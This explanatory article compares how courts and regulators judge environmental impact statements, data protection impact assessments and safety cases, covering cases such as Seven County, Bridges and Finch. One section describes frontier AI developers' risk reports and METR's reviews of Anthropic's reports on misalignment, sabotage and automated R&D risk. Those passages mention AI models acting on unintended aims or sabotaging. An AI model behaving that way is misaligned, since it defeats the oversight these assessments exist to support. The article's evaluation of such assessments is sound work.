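# How courts and regulators judge whether a pre-deployment risk assessment was adequate

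## What is a pre-deployment risk assessment, and who checks it?

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a written analysis of what could go wrong with a planned activity, how likely and how bad that would be, and what the organisation behind the plan will do about it. Many laws require one before a project, product or data system goes ahead. The organisation that writes it (the assessor) is usually the one that wants to go ahead, so an outside reviewer, such as a court, regulator or auditor, often has to judge it.

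Reviewers consider an assessment adequate if it satisfies the legal test that applies to it, so an adequate assessment can still turn out to be wrong. The tests vary by field because environmental law, data protection law and industrial safety each developed their own type of document, with different authors and different consequences for failure.

### The three documents

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS) when something it plans to do, fund or permit would have a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), an EIS analyses the likely impacts and the reasonable alternatives, draws on input from other agencies and the public, and is generally 150–300 pages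 long. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under NEPA, and historically 1% or fewer have led to an EIS. About 95% belong to categories that agencies have found to be normally harmless, and most of the rest need only a shorter environmental assessment. The agency is responsible for the EIS even when a private company will carry out the project, such as a mine or a railway.

European and UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation that controls the data writes the assessment. For British police forces, section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out the contents: a general description of the processing, an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, the measures planned against those risks, and the safeguards to protect the data and demonstrate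 compliance. The High Court applied that section in 2019 in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of AFR Locate, which scans faces in public places and compares them with a watchlist.

A safety case sets out a reasoned argument, with evidence behind it, for why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace it to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without examining its system as a whole. A safety case has four parts: objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the objectives, arguments and evidence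 apply. In some industries, the objective is to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

| Document | Who writes it | Who reviews it | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | The US federal agency that plans, funds or permits the action | A federal court, if someone sues | The court can send the decision back, cancel it or, less often, halt the project |
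| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that controls the data | In the UK, the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator) or a court | The organisation has broken the law, and the Commissioner can use enforcement powers against it |
| Safety case | The developer of the system | An internal or outside reviewer, sometimes the regulator that also takes the decision | The decision-maker has no grounds for approval |

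The burden of persuasion also differs. Someone who challenges an EIS in court has to show what is wrong with it. With a safety case, according to Buhl and colleagues, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A gap in the argument therefore counts against the developer even if no one proves that the gap is dangerous.

### How closely the reviewer looks

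Suppose a by-law requires a town council to consult the fire service and write a risk assessment before holding a fireworks display. The council consults the fire service, checks the wind records and concludes that spectators will be safe 100 metres from the launch site, but a resident objects.

A reviewer who checks only procedure asks whether the council spoke to the fire service and finished the document before the display. The council did both, so it passes, and it would have passed even if it had written 10 metres. A reviewer who checks whether the judgement was reasonable also reads the reasoning. If competent fire officers recommend anything from 80 to 150 metres, the council passes again, but 10 metres would fail. A reviewer who decides whether the judgement was right reassesses the same document and evidence, settles on 150 metres and finds against the council.

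Lawyers call this closeness of examination the standard of review. In the middle version, the reviewer shows deference by accepting 100 metres even though they would have picked 150. The usual justification is that the assessor or regulator knows the subject better than a judge does.

When US courts review an EIS, they normally ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and set it aside if it was. According to the Congressional Research Service, in practice this means checking whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself reasonably. An agency loses if it ignored an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it. Courts call the serious consideration that NEPA requires a "hard look". Judges defer to the agency on facts and policy but decide for themselves what the statute means.

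One case can therefore involve more than one standard, and the judges in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* were unusually open about this. They wrote that the court itself decides whether a police force has met its duty under section 64, and that the force needs "compliance itself", not just a reasonable attempt at it. But because an assessment involves judgement, they would not replace the force's view with their own on every point. A force fails if it worked from a demonstrably false basis or carried out the assessment in a clearly inadequate way. If it has assessed the risks conscientiously, a court that second-guesses the result "will overstep the mark".

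It is hard to tell an assessment that rests on a false premise from one that makes a debatable judgement. In a challenge to South Wales Police's assessment, the claimant argued that the force had not treated scanning passers-by as sensitive processing of their data, or recognised that it interfered with their right to private life. The High Court found that the assessment clearly described the processing and the privacy concerns, and held it adequate. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2020.

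### Four questions a reviewer may ask

Standard of review concerns how hard the reviewer looks. What the reviewer looks at is a separate matter, and it divides into four questions.

*Was the assessment done in time?* The claimant in *Bridges* complained that South Wales Police had no data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on 25 May 2018, when section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 took effect. The police did have a "Privacy Impact Assessment", whose February 2018 version dealt with data protection, and they later revised and retitled it. The judges thought the complaint had no substance because the analysis had existed throughout, whatever its title.

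One question is whether the assessment covered everything the law required. Sometimes a reviewer can settle this by comparing the document with the statute. Often, though, the parties disagree about what the law requires the assessment to cover, for instance whether an agency that approves a railway must also study the oil wells the railway will serve.

*Was its reasoning sound?* Here the reviewer follows the steps from evidence to conclusion.

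Some laws don't require a risk assessment to reach an acceptable conclusion. The Supreme Court has said that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency that reports fully and candidly that a dam will destroy a valley has satisfied NEPA and may build the dam. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, so it would fail if it reported just as candidly that the system was lethal.

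Since the questions are separate, a document can pass on one and fail on another. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might speed up AI research substantially well before it could automate the work completely. METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated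 that the model could not do the work. But it found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone.

METR regularly separates these points. In its March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR graded "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor" separately. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places.

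### Adequate and accurate

METR's verdict on the Opus 4.6 report describes an assessment that was inadequate but, as far as anyone can tell, reached the right conclusion. An assessment can also be adequate and still be wrong. If a freak gust carries a burning fragment 120 metres into the crowd, the council's assessment was still reasonable given the wind records it had. Had the council guessed at 100 metres without looking anything up, its assessment would have been poor even if nobody was hurt.

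Courts judge adequacy largely on the material the assessor had at the time. In NEPA cases, the judge reads the agency's own record and typically accepts the agency's findings of fact. This approach is fairer, and for rare disasters the outcome is weak evidence of whether the assessment was sound. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative safety case that defines unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or higher of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a developer claims to be below that limit but the true risk is one in ten thousand, a thousand times the limit, the system still has a 99.99% chance of avoiding such an event in a given year and about a 99% chance of avoiding one for a century. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence for the developer's claim, and a reviewer must rely mostly on the argument for it.

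Reviewers therefore need to be able to tell good arguments from bad, but there is little evidence about whether they can. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies have examined whether they are, and that some critics think they create a false sense of assurance.

### Two layers of review

In many fields, a court judges the assessor only indirectly. A company submits its assessment to a regulator, the regulator accepts it, and an objector takes the regulator to court. If the fire service had to license the fireworks, the judge would ask whether it had acted reasonably in accepting the council's case for 100 metres, not whether 100 metres was safe.

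The US Supreme Court decided a dispute of this kind on 29 May 2025. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railways, had authorised a new 88-mile line in the Uinta Basin in Utah. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Board had not looked hard enough at the consequences, and a federal appeals court agreed that its analysis was too narrow. According to ELR's summary of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices held, 8–0, that the appeals court had failed to give the Board the substantial deference NEPA requires. They also held that the Board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place from the line. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the second holding as narrowing what agencies must study, in addition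 to the deference courts owe them. The justices were reviewing how the appeals court had reviewed the Board, and it was not their role to decide whether the railway was a good idea.

Under NEPA the layers are somewhat less distinct, because the agency that gives permission is also responsible for the EIS. *Bridges* had only one layer, because the court judged the police force directly. It said the Information Commissioner should approach a DPIA in the same way.

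Leniency can add up across the two layers of review. A regulator may accept anything within a reasonable range from the company, and a court may then accept any reasonable decision by the regulator, so a weak assessment can survive even though neither reviewer would have written it. The regulator's review is also nearly always the only one. Historically, objectors have litigated fewer than 1% of the federal actions subject to NEPA.

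### What frontier AI developers write

The leading AI developers now produce documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, in which models act on aims their developer did not intend. The section contains eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic issues these reports periodically, so one report covers several models, some of them unreleased. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI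 required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. Some of this documentation responds to legislation. For example, OpenAI's frontier governance framework takes its definitions of covered models from California law and the EU AI Act.

The adequacy of a pre-deployment risk assessment is open to question because the developer writes it, usually sets its thresholds and then decides whether to deploy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, said that the company's Risk Reports improved transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic has since brought in outsiders. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's board, to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewer. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*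 announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic's reasoning was that an evaluator can examine what the company cannot safely publish.

The terms of such reviews still come from the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. When METR had deeper access, Anthropic had more to withhold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration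 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

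## How closely do US courts examine an environmental impact statement?

US courts check that a federal agency has considered and disclosed the environmental effects of what it plans to do, and they leave almost everything else to the agency. After NEPA took effect in 1970, a federal appeals court at first promised rigorous enforcement. Since 1978, the Supreme Court has restricted how closely lower courts may review agencies' work, most sharply in May 2025.

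### What NEPA requires

Section 101 of NEPA sets out a policy that the federal government should use "all practicable means" to protect the environment. The procedure in section 102 requires a "detailed statement", now known as an EIS, which must cover the likely effects, the alternatives, and the harm that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead.

Courts enforce NEPA's procedure but not its policy, which is why the Supreme Court calls the statute "purely procedural". The Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) illustrates this. A company wanted to run a downhill ski resort in a national forest, and the Forest Service prepared an EIS before granting the permit. The Service listed steps that might reduce the harm to wildlife and air quality, but it described them as conceptual, and state and local governments would have had to take most of them off-site.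 An appeals court found this inadequate and required a detailed plan for reducing the harm and, where the Service lacked information, a "worst case analysis".

The justices unanimously disagreed. An agency has to discuss ways of reducing harm in enough detail for readers to judge the consequences fairly, but it need not adopt a complete plan. It also need not describe the worst case. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA, had once required that, but dropped the rule after critics said it gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. The replacement rule required an agency that lacked information to summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. The Forest Service could therefore permit the resort without a guarantee that anyone would deal with the pollution, provided it had first examined and reported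 it.

### The hard look

The strict reading of this duty came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. Its 1971 decision in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* concerned the Commission's rules for licensing nuclear plants. Under those rules, the staff wrote an environmental statement for each plant, which would "accompany" the application to a hearing board, but the board would ignore it unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue.

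The judges wrote that this reading would let officials comply by passing unopened folders to one another. They also thought it unrealistic to expect an objector with enough information, energy and money every time, so the board had to examine the staff's work even when nobody complained. They told the Commission to rewrite its rules and rejected delay and cost as excuses.

The same judges said that courts "probably cannot" reverse a decision on its merits unless the agency struck an arbitrary balance or clearly gave the environment too little weight. Behimer and Courchesne report in *NEPA Without CEQ* that no challenge of that kind has ever succeeded. Challengers can, however, win a ruling that the agency did not properly consider the environmental effects. By 1976 the Supreme Court was calling the consideration it expected a "hard look".

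The D.C. Circuit kept pressing the nuclear regulators until the U.S. Supreme Court stopped it in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). The Commission had held a two-day hearing on the environmental effects of reprocessing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste, so that it could use one set of figures for every plant. More than 40 people and organisations sent written comments, but the Commission did not allow opponents to cross-examine the staff whose report the figures were based on. The D.C. Circuit found these procedures inadequate and threw out the resulting rule.

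The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Courts generally cannot require more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency may choose to offer more, but judges may not require it because they think it would work better. In a companion case, the justices also rejected the D.C. Circuit's view that an environmental impact statement for two reactors was invalid because it had not examined energy conservation as an alternative. The Commission had asked objectors to show enough to make a reasonable person inquire further, and the justices thought that was fair.

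This meant objectors who wanted the agency to study something more now had to explain the point clearly while the agency was still deciding. The agency still had to consider every significant effect for itself, as it had since 1971.

### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

The waste figures came before the U.S. Supreme Court again five years later, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, required licensing boards to use a table when they weighed a plant's costs and benefits. The table listed the resources consumed and pollution released in fuelling a typical reactor for a year and dealing with its waste. The Commission had not yet found a site for the underground repository that would store the most dangerous waste long-term, but it assumed that nothing would escape once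 it had sealed the repository. This was known as the zero-release assumption.

The Commission admitted that its figure of zero for releases from buried waste might be wrong. Water could enter after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, dissolve the waste and carry it out. But the Commission thought this unlikely if the waste was buried several hundred metres down in bedded salt, which tends to close up after some kinds of breach. Its staff had modelled the flow of contaminated water and found the consequences insignificant. The Commission had also been deliberately pessimistic elsewhere in the table, assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before sealing. It therefore left the figure at zero and told licensing boards not to reconsider the uncertainty for each plant.

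The D.C. Circuit objected to the final instruction, which required every board to use zero, because it meant that a risk the Commission itself acknowledged could never affect a decision to license a plant.

The justices reversed 8–0, and Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the Commission had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants, and was studying disposal of the waste in separate programmes. Second, the zero was a single entry in a table that, taken as a whole, overstated the harm. Third, the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The judges only had to check that the Commission had considered the relevant factors and connected the facts rationally to its choice.

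Courts have some reason to defer more to an agency's predictions than to its findings of fact, although predictions are also where the agency is most likely to be wrong. If an agency finds that a river contains no trout, a judge can compare the finding with the surveys in the agency's record. But no record shows how a salt bed will behave in a thousand years, so a judge who wanted to check that prediction would have to choose between experts' models, and the agency's scientists are better at that.

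The zero-release assumption was easier to uphold than it might seem, because nobody seriously disputed that leak-free storage was the most likely outcome, and the Commission had published its doubts. It would presumably have lost if it had entered zero without mentioning water or faults. One of O'Connor's reasons looks weak to a sceptic, because overestimating the gas released in the first 20 years doesn't show how much a flooded repository might release centuries later. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, complained that the Commission should decide openly whether to license any reactors at all given the waste problem, rather than conceal its approval in a table of numbers.

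*Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law journal article that uses this litigation as its example, raises a more general objection than Gilinsky's. It opposes courts giving agencies special deference at the frontiers of science. It also argues that an agency's decision about how much proof to demand mixes technical judgements with ethical choices. Geologists can use their expertise to estimate the chance of a leak, but not to decide how small that chance must be before a regulator may call it zero.

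In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this restraint to evidence that emerges after an agency has finished its environmental impact statement (EIS). The Army Corps of Engineers planned a dam at Elk Creek in Oregon, and in 1980 it predicted no major effect on fish. Objectors later pointed to a soil survey that bore on how cloudy the water would become, and asked for a new supplement to the EIS. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the justices held that new information sometimes obliges an agency to write a supplement, but that a court should overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary. The Corps had not expressly commented on the soil survey, but the Court accepted the agency's conclusion that the water would be no cloudier than predicted, because the Corps had studied the question in depth in 1974 and 1979.

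### Seven County: an 88-mile railway

Lower courts continued to disagree about how closely to examine these statements, and the Supreme Court returned to the question in *Seven County*, the 2025 railway case. Seven Utah counties wanted to connect the rural Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Producers were trucking the basin's oil along narrow mountain roads, and the railway was meant mainly to carry more of it to refineries, chiefly on the Gulf Coast.

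The Surface Transportation Board published a draft EIS in October 2020, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and finished the document in August 2021. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, said it ran to over 3,600 pages. Justice Sotomayor said the report itself was 600 pages and the rest was appendices and replies to comments.

The Board studied how building and running the line would affect wetlands, air quality, wildlife and land use. It also forecast how many new wells the line might encourage, and estimated that the extra oil would add between 0.04% and 0.1% to global greenhouse gas emissions. But it did not fully analyse the effects of more drilling in the basin or more refining elsewhere, because it regulated neither activity and considered future wells speculative.

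In December 2021 the Board approved the line. One member dissented because he thought the Board could refuse permission on account of the drilling. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have examined them more closely, for example by using expected train traffic to estimate the effects of refining in particular regions. The court cancelled both the EIS and the approval.

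Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that the meaning of "detailed" in the statute is a question of law for judges, but that which details a particular EIS needs is mostly a question of fact. He reasoned that the agency knows better than a court what would help it decide. He treated the choice of alternatives, the significance of effects and the depth of the analysis the same way, and wrote that courts should not "micromanage" these choices as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

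He then applied this to the scope of the study. NEPA requires agencies to study the "proposed action", which here was 88 miles of track. Pollution from that track would fall within the study even if a river carried it many miles away. Oil wells were a separate project, and agencies need not study the effects of separate projects even when they can foresee them. The case for leaving out the wells was stronger still because other bodies regulated them. Where it is unclear whether two developments form one project, courts should accept any reasonable line the agency draws.

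The last step concerned remedies. An EIS is only one input to a decision, so a court has to ask whether the decision itself was reasonable and reasonably explained. If the EIS is deficient, the court does not necessarily have to cancel the approval, at least if there is no reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. The railway's approval could therefore have survived even if the Board had set the scope of its study too narrowly.

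Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result without most of this reasoning. Railways in the United States are common carriers, which must carry any goods on reasonable request, and Congress has told the Board to favour new lines. She concluded that the Board therefore had no power to reject the line, or to limit its oil traffic, on the basis of what other people would do with the oil. Under a 2004 precedent on trucks from Mexico, an agency need not study effects that it cannot lawfully prevent.

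Sotomayor's reasoning matters for agencies with wider powers, because she wrote that the more authority an agency has to consider and prevent a harm, the greater its duty to study it. If a regulator may refuse a pipeline because of the gas wells it would encourage, her approach would normally require the regulator to study the wells or give a non-arbitrary reason why they were too remote. Kavanaugh's approach would let it leave the wells out of its study simply by calling them a separate project.

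### What has happened since

Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court in giving agencies more deference under NEPA. Babst (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*, surveyed the early appeals. The D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to a gas pipeline and wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or should be. The Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the country's public land, also applied the new deference to environmental assessments, which are shorter than impact statements.

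The best count comes from the law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), which found that agencies prevailed in over 80% of the 44 decisions it examined. (The online text can show "449" because the mark for footnote 9 follows the number.) WilmerHale advises companies that want projects approved. It gives no success rate for earlier years, so the 80% doesn't show how much *Seven County* changed. More tellingly, it reports that some judges did not require agencies to explain how they had set a project's boundaries. These judges worked out the boundaries themselves and then deferred to them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a decision be "reasonably explained".

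Agencies have lost when they left out what a reader would need to judge the effects. In Washington State, a court cancelled a Forest Service analysis because the maps were too vague for the public to comment on, and so was the plan to decide later, based on conditions on the ground, how to treat the forest. In Alaska, a court found that the Service had built growth projections into its statement of the project's purpose and had defined that purpose so narrowly that no real alternative could satisfy it.

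In a Montana case from December 2025, a court cancelled the Forest Service's approval of logging on 16,500 acres near Yellowstone National Park, along with temporary roads. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* explains that the Service had not committed to where the logging or the roads would go. The Service had estimated the mileage of the roads, but grizzly bears need habitat at some distance from roads, so the same mileage can do little harm or a great deal depending on where the roads run. The court relied on forestry and endangered species law as well as NEPA, so the case doesn't show whether the NEPA claim would have succeeded alone.

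These rulings are compatible with *Seven County*. The judges found that the agency had not described the project well enough to study it, or had decided the outcome before starting the study. They could reach those findings without preferring one expert's forecast to another's.

### Sending the statement back

Cancelling an approval is still the ordinary remedy when an agency breaks the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a court can instead leave the approval in force and return the assessment for correction. WilmerHale reports that judges who find fault have increasingly done this. They do so when the error is discrete and cancellation would be very disruptive.

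The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia went through the reasoning in detail in *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum*, decided on 21 May 2026. In March 2023 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management had offered about 73 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico for oil and gas leasing. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2025 that the Bureau's environmental impact statement was deficient because it used outdated energy data to estimate emissions and did not respond to a report that the endangered Rice's whale ranged more widely than scientists had thought. Mehta wrote then that a proper study might well have changed the scope of the sale.

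A year later, Mehta left the leases in place. Before cancelling an agency's decision, D.C. courts consider how serious the flaw is, including whether the agency could probably justify the same decision on a second attempt, and how much disruption cancellation would cause. By 2026 the Bureau had written another EIS and reaffirmed the sale. Mehta did not decide whether the new analysis was adequate, but he thought it showed a serious possibility that the Bureau could support its original choice. Cancellation would also have disrupted the companies, which had paid almost $250 million for their leases and spent years planning around them.

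The environmental groups replied that they had sued before the sale, so the companies knew of the lawsuit when they bid. Mehta accepted that this was relevant to weighing the companies' losses but still counted them. His decision was easier because Congress had ordered the sale, so the groups could not ask him to undo it and sought only a pause in activity. It also helped that any drilling plan would need further environmental review.

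### Is so much deference justified?

Kavanaugh's argument for deference rests on expertise, delay and the growing length of the documents. Expertise is a good reason to leave a forecast of repository leaks to nuclear scientists, but a weaker reason to let a railway regulator decide whether a study of an oil railway should cover oil wells. Behimer and Courchesne argue that the majority misapplied *Baltimore Gas* because the Court in 1983 reserved its greatest deference for predictions at the frontiers of science, but in 2025 cited the same words for scientific and predictive judgements of every kind. The Board's figures partly support this argument. The Board had already forecast wells and emissions, so a lack of scientific knowledge does not fully explain why it went no further.

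Delay is a real problem, as the railway shows. The Board took about fifteen months from application to final EIS, while construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled, almost three and a half years after the approval. It is less certain that NEPA suits delay projects in general. Kavanaugh asserted that intrusive rulings had slowed or blocked many projects, but he gave no figures, and Sotomayor criticised him for resting so much on policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers consider the concern "overblown", and few of the actions that NEPA covers end up in court. But Kavanaugh argues that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies slower and wordier even on projects that no one challenges, and counting lawsuits would not measure any such effect.

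In 2023 Congress limited an EIS to 150 pages, with more for unusually complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish. The page limit strengthens the case for some deference, since an agency has to leave things out to meet it and can't be at fault for every omission.

The main argument on the other side is that lenient review weakens agencies' incentive to look for problems. An agency that wants to approve a project has little to gain by searching for reasons against it, and does so partly because a court might otherwise cancel the approval. A broad zone of reasonableness makes cancellation less likely, and sending a statement back without cancelling the approval makes losing in court less serious for the agency. The rule on remedies also favours an agency that has already made up its mind, because the more certain it is to approve the project whatever the EIS contains, the less reason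 a judge has to think that a better EIS would have mattered. WilmerHale tells its clients that starting construction can strengthen the argument against cancellation.

Agencies still have reasons to look for harms. They can't predict which remedy a judge will choose, and the Forest Service lost its approvals outright in Montana and Washington. They also have to publish what they find, and Sotomayor stressed that publication makes them answerable for the harm they accept. But publication only helps with harms the agency has studied.

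There isn't yet much evidence on whether agencies now examine environmental effects less carefully. The decisions since May 2025 mostly concern assessments that agencies prepared under older, stricter procedures, so the success rate shows how judges have changed but very little about the agencies. CEQ withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025, and many agencies' new procedures no longer require a separate analysis of cumulative effects, an issue on which agencies have continued to lose in court. WilmerHale expects courts to defer even more once they review assessments prepared under the new procedures.

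## When do courts outside the United States demand more of an environmental assessment?

Courts in Britain, the European Union and Australia demand more of an assessment when legislation makes approval depend on a specific requirement, such as covering a particular effect or reaching a certain degree of certainty. When legislation leaves the matter to a council's or regulator's judgement, these courts can be as lenient as American ones.

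### The English starting point

In England, the developer of a project likely to have significant environmental effects must submit an environmental statement with its planning application. The local planning authority, usually the council, then decides whether to give permission. The lenient approach to these statements comes from the High Court judge Sullivan (2003) in *Blewett, R (on the application of) v Derbyshire County Council*.

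Derbyshire County Council had let a company it partly owned tip about 850,000 cubic metres of waste into a void at a former colliery. John Blewett, who lived nearby, had chronic bronchitis and said the existing tips had made it worse. He argued that the environmental statement had not properly assessed the risks to health and groundwater. The statement ran to 15 chapters but covered health in two paragraphs. It also left the final design of the lining that would keep polluted water in to a later permit from the Environment Agency.

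Sullivan rejected the argument. A council decides whether a statement contains enough information, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable council could have reached that decision. He expected statements to have gaps, because developers write them about their own projects. The council therefore has to publish the statement, consult expert bodies and the public, and consider their replies with the statement. In Derbyshire this worked roughly as intended. The Environment Agency raised concerns about groundwater, the company answered them in a further report, and the Agency then had no objection in principle. A statement fails only if it is so deficient that nobody could reasonably call it an environmental statement, and Sullivan thought such cases would be "few and far between".

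Sullivan did accept a limit that the Court of Appeal had set earlier that year in *Gillespie*. A council may leave details for later, but it must form its own view of the likely harm before it gives permission. *Gillespie* was about a contaminated former gasworks. A High Court judge had cancelled a minister's permission, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the minister had been wrong to assume that a clean-up nobody had yet designed would succeed. Sullivan thought the landfill was different because the company had proposed a specific and quite ordinary lining.

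Blewett still won, because Sullivan accepted gaps in the developer's document but not in the council's own thinking. Government policy was that councils should consider whether a waste scheme was the "best practicable environmental option", or BPEO, and Sullivan found that Derbyshire had not really done so. According to Estates Gazette's *High Court backs Glapwell landfill challenge* (2003), he said that repeating the acronym "however frequently" was not adequate consideration, and he cancelled the permission.

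Developers still rely on his reasoning about environmental statements. *Appellant Legal Response to Clarke* (2026), a developer's submission to a planning inquiry, quotes it to argue that adequacy is mainly for the decision-maker to judge.

### Leaving out the burning of the oil

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a plan to extract oil at Horse Hill in Surrey. The environmental statement estimated the greenhouse gases the site itself would release, but not those from burning the oil. The council accepted the statement. It argued in court that it was entitled to judge for itself whether the emissions from burning the oil were effects of the project (New Law Journal, 2024).

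The justices split 3–2. Both sides accepted that someone would inevitably refine and burn the oil. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, reasoned that the emissions were therefore an effect of extracting it, and the legislation required the assessment to cover the project's likely significant effects. He did not think councils could choose whether to count the emissions, because two councils could then assess identical wells differently. In dissent, Lord Sales thought that national government was better placed than a local council to deal with such emissions.

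*Finch* is compatible with *Blewett* because the council still mostly decides how much a statement should say about a subject, but whether the subject belongs in the statement can be a question of law. Consultation could not easily have filled the gap in Surrey, because people there had no estimate of the emissions to dispute, whereas people in Derbyshire could read and dispute what the company had written about groundwater. Leigh Day's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a memorandum by the claimant's solicitors, describes public consultation as key to the ruling.

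In *Finch*, Leggatt accepted that an assessment need not cover a possible effect if the evidence is too weak to support a reasoned conclusion that it is likely. A council may also still approve the wells after reading the full emissions figure. *Finch* requires more information than the US Supreme Court did a year later in *Seven County*, which let a railway regulator leave out oil drilling it had foreseen, but neither ruling determines whether a project should be approved.

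### Rosebank and Jackdaw

*Finch* soon affected much larger projects. The UK government had approved Shell's Jackdaw gas field in 2022 and Equinor and Ithaca's Rosebank field in 2023. Rosebank is thought to be the largest undeveloped oil and gas field in UK waters. Neither project's environmental assessment covered the emissions from burning the oil and gas that the companies would extract. When challenges by Greenpeace and another campaign group, Uplift, reached Scotland's Court of Session, all parties agreed that the approvals were unlawful. In *Petitions by Greenpeace Limited and Uplift for judicial review*, Lord Ericht (2025) had to decide the remedy.

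The companies asked Ericht to declare the approvals unlawful but leave them in force. Shell said it had spent about £713 million on the main parts of Jackdaw by August 2024, and that a 12-month suspension would cost at least £200 million more. Equinor said it had spent £466 million on Rosebank by late 2023. Ericht made no findings on these figures, some of which the campaigners disputed.

The judge cancelled the approvals because cancellation is the normal remedy and the omitted emissions might have changed the decisions. He added that the result would have been the same even if the emissions could not have changed them. He quoted Leggatt's view that a government that authorises a harmful project should do so "with full knowledge of these consequences", even when that knowledge will make no difference. Under *Seven County*, by contrast, a court can leave an approval in place if a fuller study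 would not have changed it.

Ericht also gave less weight to the money already spent than Judge Mehta later did in *Healthy Gulf*. In his view the companies had gone ahead at their own risk, because they knew when they got their approvals that the law was unsettled. The Court of Appeal had already split over *Finch* before the Jackdaw approval, and the Supreme Court had heard the case before Rosebank's.

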